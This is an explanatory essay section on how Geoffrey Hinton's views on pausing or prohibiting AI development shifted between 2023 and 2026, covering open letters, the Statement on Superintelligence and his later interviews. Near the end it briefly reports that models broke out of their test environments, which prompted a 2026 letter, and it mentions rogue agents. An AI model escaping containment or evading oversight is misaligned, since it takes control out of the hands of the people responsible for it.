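His argument that day was more about money than about China. IT World Canada quoted him as saying there was "too much economic gain from going fast". He gave the example of OpenAI, where he said people had tried to slow things down in a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won". He was presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. If a board with a duty to put safety first could not restrain OpenAI, a letter was unlikely to restrain every AI company.

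According to The Logic's headline, however, he used the same talk to call for a ban on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Hinton put his name to several other texts that year:

- In February, he joined a letter from FLI and The Elders, a group founded by Nelson Mandela, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oppenheimer’s Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens “Life on Earth”*. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* concerns climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as "ungoverned AI".
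- He and Bengio endorsed a letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to be more open about risks, as SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) later recalled.
- He signed a letter urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to enact a law making large companies liable for catastrophes their models caused. Gizmodo reported that Newsom vetoed it under pressure from technology companies, including Google.
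- The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between leading scientists from different countries, lists him as a signatory of its Beijing and Venice statements.

None of these asked laboratories to stop training their largest models, though the Venice statement came closest. Fortune (2024) reported that the signatories wanted each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents and, in the long term, a new international body to prevent the development of some models. So Hinton had accepted the idea of blocking dangerous systems about a year before he signed a statement devoted to it.

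### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

FLI did not say how anyone would establish either condition, such as which scientists count or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported that in a poll FLI published at the launch, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. By FLI's own figures, the public was not ready to lift the prohibition.

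The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's page, FLI describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the wording in Hardin's press release is "most cognitive tasks". Under the press release's looser wording, the prohibition would apply to earlier and less capable systems.

The evidence that Hinton signed is good. Hardin lists him and Bengio at the head of the initial signatories, and the Future of Life Institute named both again in a newsletter that gives the release date as 22 October. The press release is now dated March 2026, which could mislead readers about the order of events. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton in its headline on the day of release. Bengio supplied a comment explaining what he wanted, as he had in 2023. Hardin quotes nothing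 from Hinton, so Hinton's reasons for signing have to be inferred.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No fixed end |
| Conditions for ending it | None, though laboratories were to write safety protocols in the meantime | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
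| Addressee | AI laboratories, with governments to step in if they did not act quickly | None named |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |

The 2025 prohibition could last far longer than the pause, but it covers much less. The pause FLI requested in 2023 would have stopped the laboratories' next big training runs. The 2025 signatories wanted to forbid something nobody had yet built, so a company could keep training better models until somebody decided that the next one came too close to it. FLI did not say who would decide. Hardin writes that the signatories were calling for controllable tools in medicine, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development".

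People disagreed about what to call the statement. Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter, and Bloomberg called it a ban. Russell's description is too mild, because the statement's operative word is "prohibition". "Conditional prohibition" is the most accurate short description, and it also distinguishes the statement from the pause letter.

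Signing it is slightly inconsistent with what Hinton said in May 2023, when he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023). His objection about secret work also applies to a prohibition, and FLI's short text contains nothing about verification.

But he could hold both views. A prohibition suggests a law, which would bind a company's competitors too. This one would also still allow the medical and scientific uses he had defended in 2023. And FLI said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts oppose a rush to superintelligence, which the statement could do even if no government acted on it. Bengio had signed the pause letter for much the same reason. Hinton may have come to see signing as a way to warn people, though he has not said so.

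### A second FLI letter and the first

Like The Decoder's headline about the "AI Pause group", BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* could make readers think of the wrong letter. It began by saying that Bengio and Hinton had signed "yet another open letter", and later called them a "duo" who had signed several. Both remarks are true, but they suggest that the two men signed all the same letters, when only Bengio signed the one in March 2023.

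Other outlets described the new statement in the old letter's terms. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that the signatories were calling for "a pause". SiliconANGLE's headline described Hinton and Bengio as urging the "suspension of AGI development". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

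A search for Hinton and a pause now turns up reports that he signed an FLI text calling for one, alongside Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari. The other four also signed the 2023 letter, so only the date and wording show that these reports are about a different text.

### What he said in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI's capabilities had exceeded anyone's ability to understand and control them. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. Two days later, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported that Hinton had told ABC Radio in Australia that the warning was sensible.

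Wood paraphrases Hinton on this point, so "joins calls to slow" is the headline's wording, not Hinton's. In the same paraphrase, Hinton said nobody knows whether people can keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems before solving that problem. This is close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

Under Amodei's proposal, training would continue throughout at a limited speed, so it is not a pause either. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. He then wanted leading companies in democratic countries to agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. He conceded that this would need government help, including waivers from competition law. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

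Hinton discussed the plan at more length on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October. *Hinton最新访谈* ("Hinton's latest interview", 2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that he gave the plan an A and Amodei an A+ for his courage in proposing it publicly. He also rejected the idea that the only options were racing ahead and stopping completely. He said that some companies and countries would be willing to slow down and others would not, and that AI was already too useful and profitable to stop.

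His preferred remedy was an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, under which a company would have to prove that a powerful model was safe before releasing it. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. Huxiu gives his remarks in translation, mixed with its own commentary, so its account is good evidence of his position but not of his exact words. He compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an undated newsletter post, quotes him in English as saying that "progress is like the accelerator, but regulation is the steering wheel".

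A week after the podcast, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in another open letter. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient.

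BetaKit, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), traced the letter to incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments, starting with the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter's demands concern how companies test and contain powerful models, and a company could meet all of them without postponing any training runs.

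Hinton's language was still getting darker. On the day of the letter, The Guardian published an interview, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton replied that if you heard there was a 10 percent chance of a bus crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". Taken literally, that is an argument for not building superintelligence at all, but Constantin does not quote Hinton drawing that conclusion.

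In early November, TechRadar quoted him going further: "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it." He also thought governments might not regulate AI properly until after a serious incident. In May 2023, he had told PBS that stopping development would be a big mistake.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto later that month, he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him comparing human supervision of such a system to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". Her report contains no comment from him about a pause, and a news search found none from the first days of December.

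### Whether he changed his mind

In February 2024 Hinton said that slowing AI down was neither feasible nor the main point, but in September 2026 he endorsed a warning whose central demand was to slow down. None of these reports gives his reason for the change. The incidents of that summer may have swayed him, since he told The Guardian that people had recently dismissed rogue agents as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He may also have been influenced by the fact that the head of a leading laboratory was now asking for limits and for governments to help. In 2024 he had cited OpenAI as proof that commercial pressure would defeat any attempt to slow down.

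There is much less evidence that he changed his mind about halting development. His signature on the Statement on Superintelligence and his remark that it would be foolish to build systems nobody can control both suggest that he did, but they concern superintelligence, not AI in general. The "better off" remark expresses regret about the past, and TechRadar reports that he thought there was still time. The October podcast is evidence against a change of mind, because he gave nearly the same reason for thinking AI unstoppable as he had in May 2023, that some companies and countries would carry on.

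The record therefore better fits the view that Hinton supports a conditional prohibition on superintelligence and slower progress towards it, but still doubts that companies would stop voluntarily. That would explain why he praised Amodei's plan and called a complete stop unrealistic within the same hour. This is an inference, because none of these interviewers is reported to have asked him whether he would sign the pause letter today.
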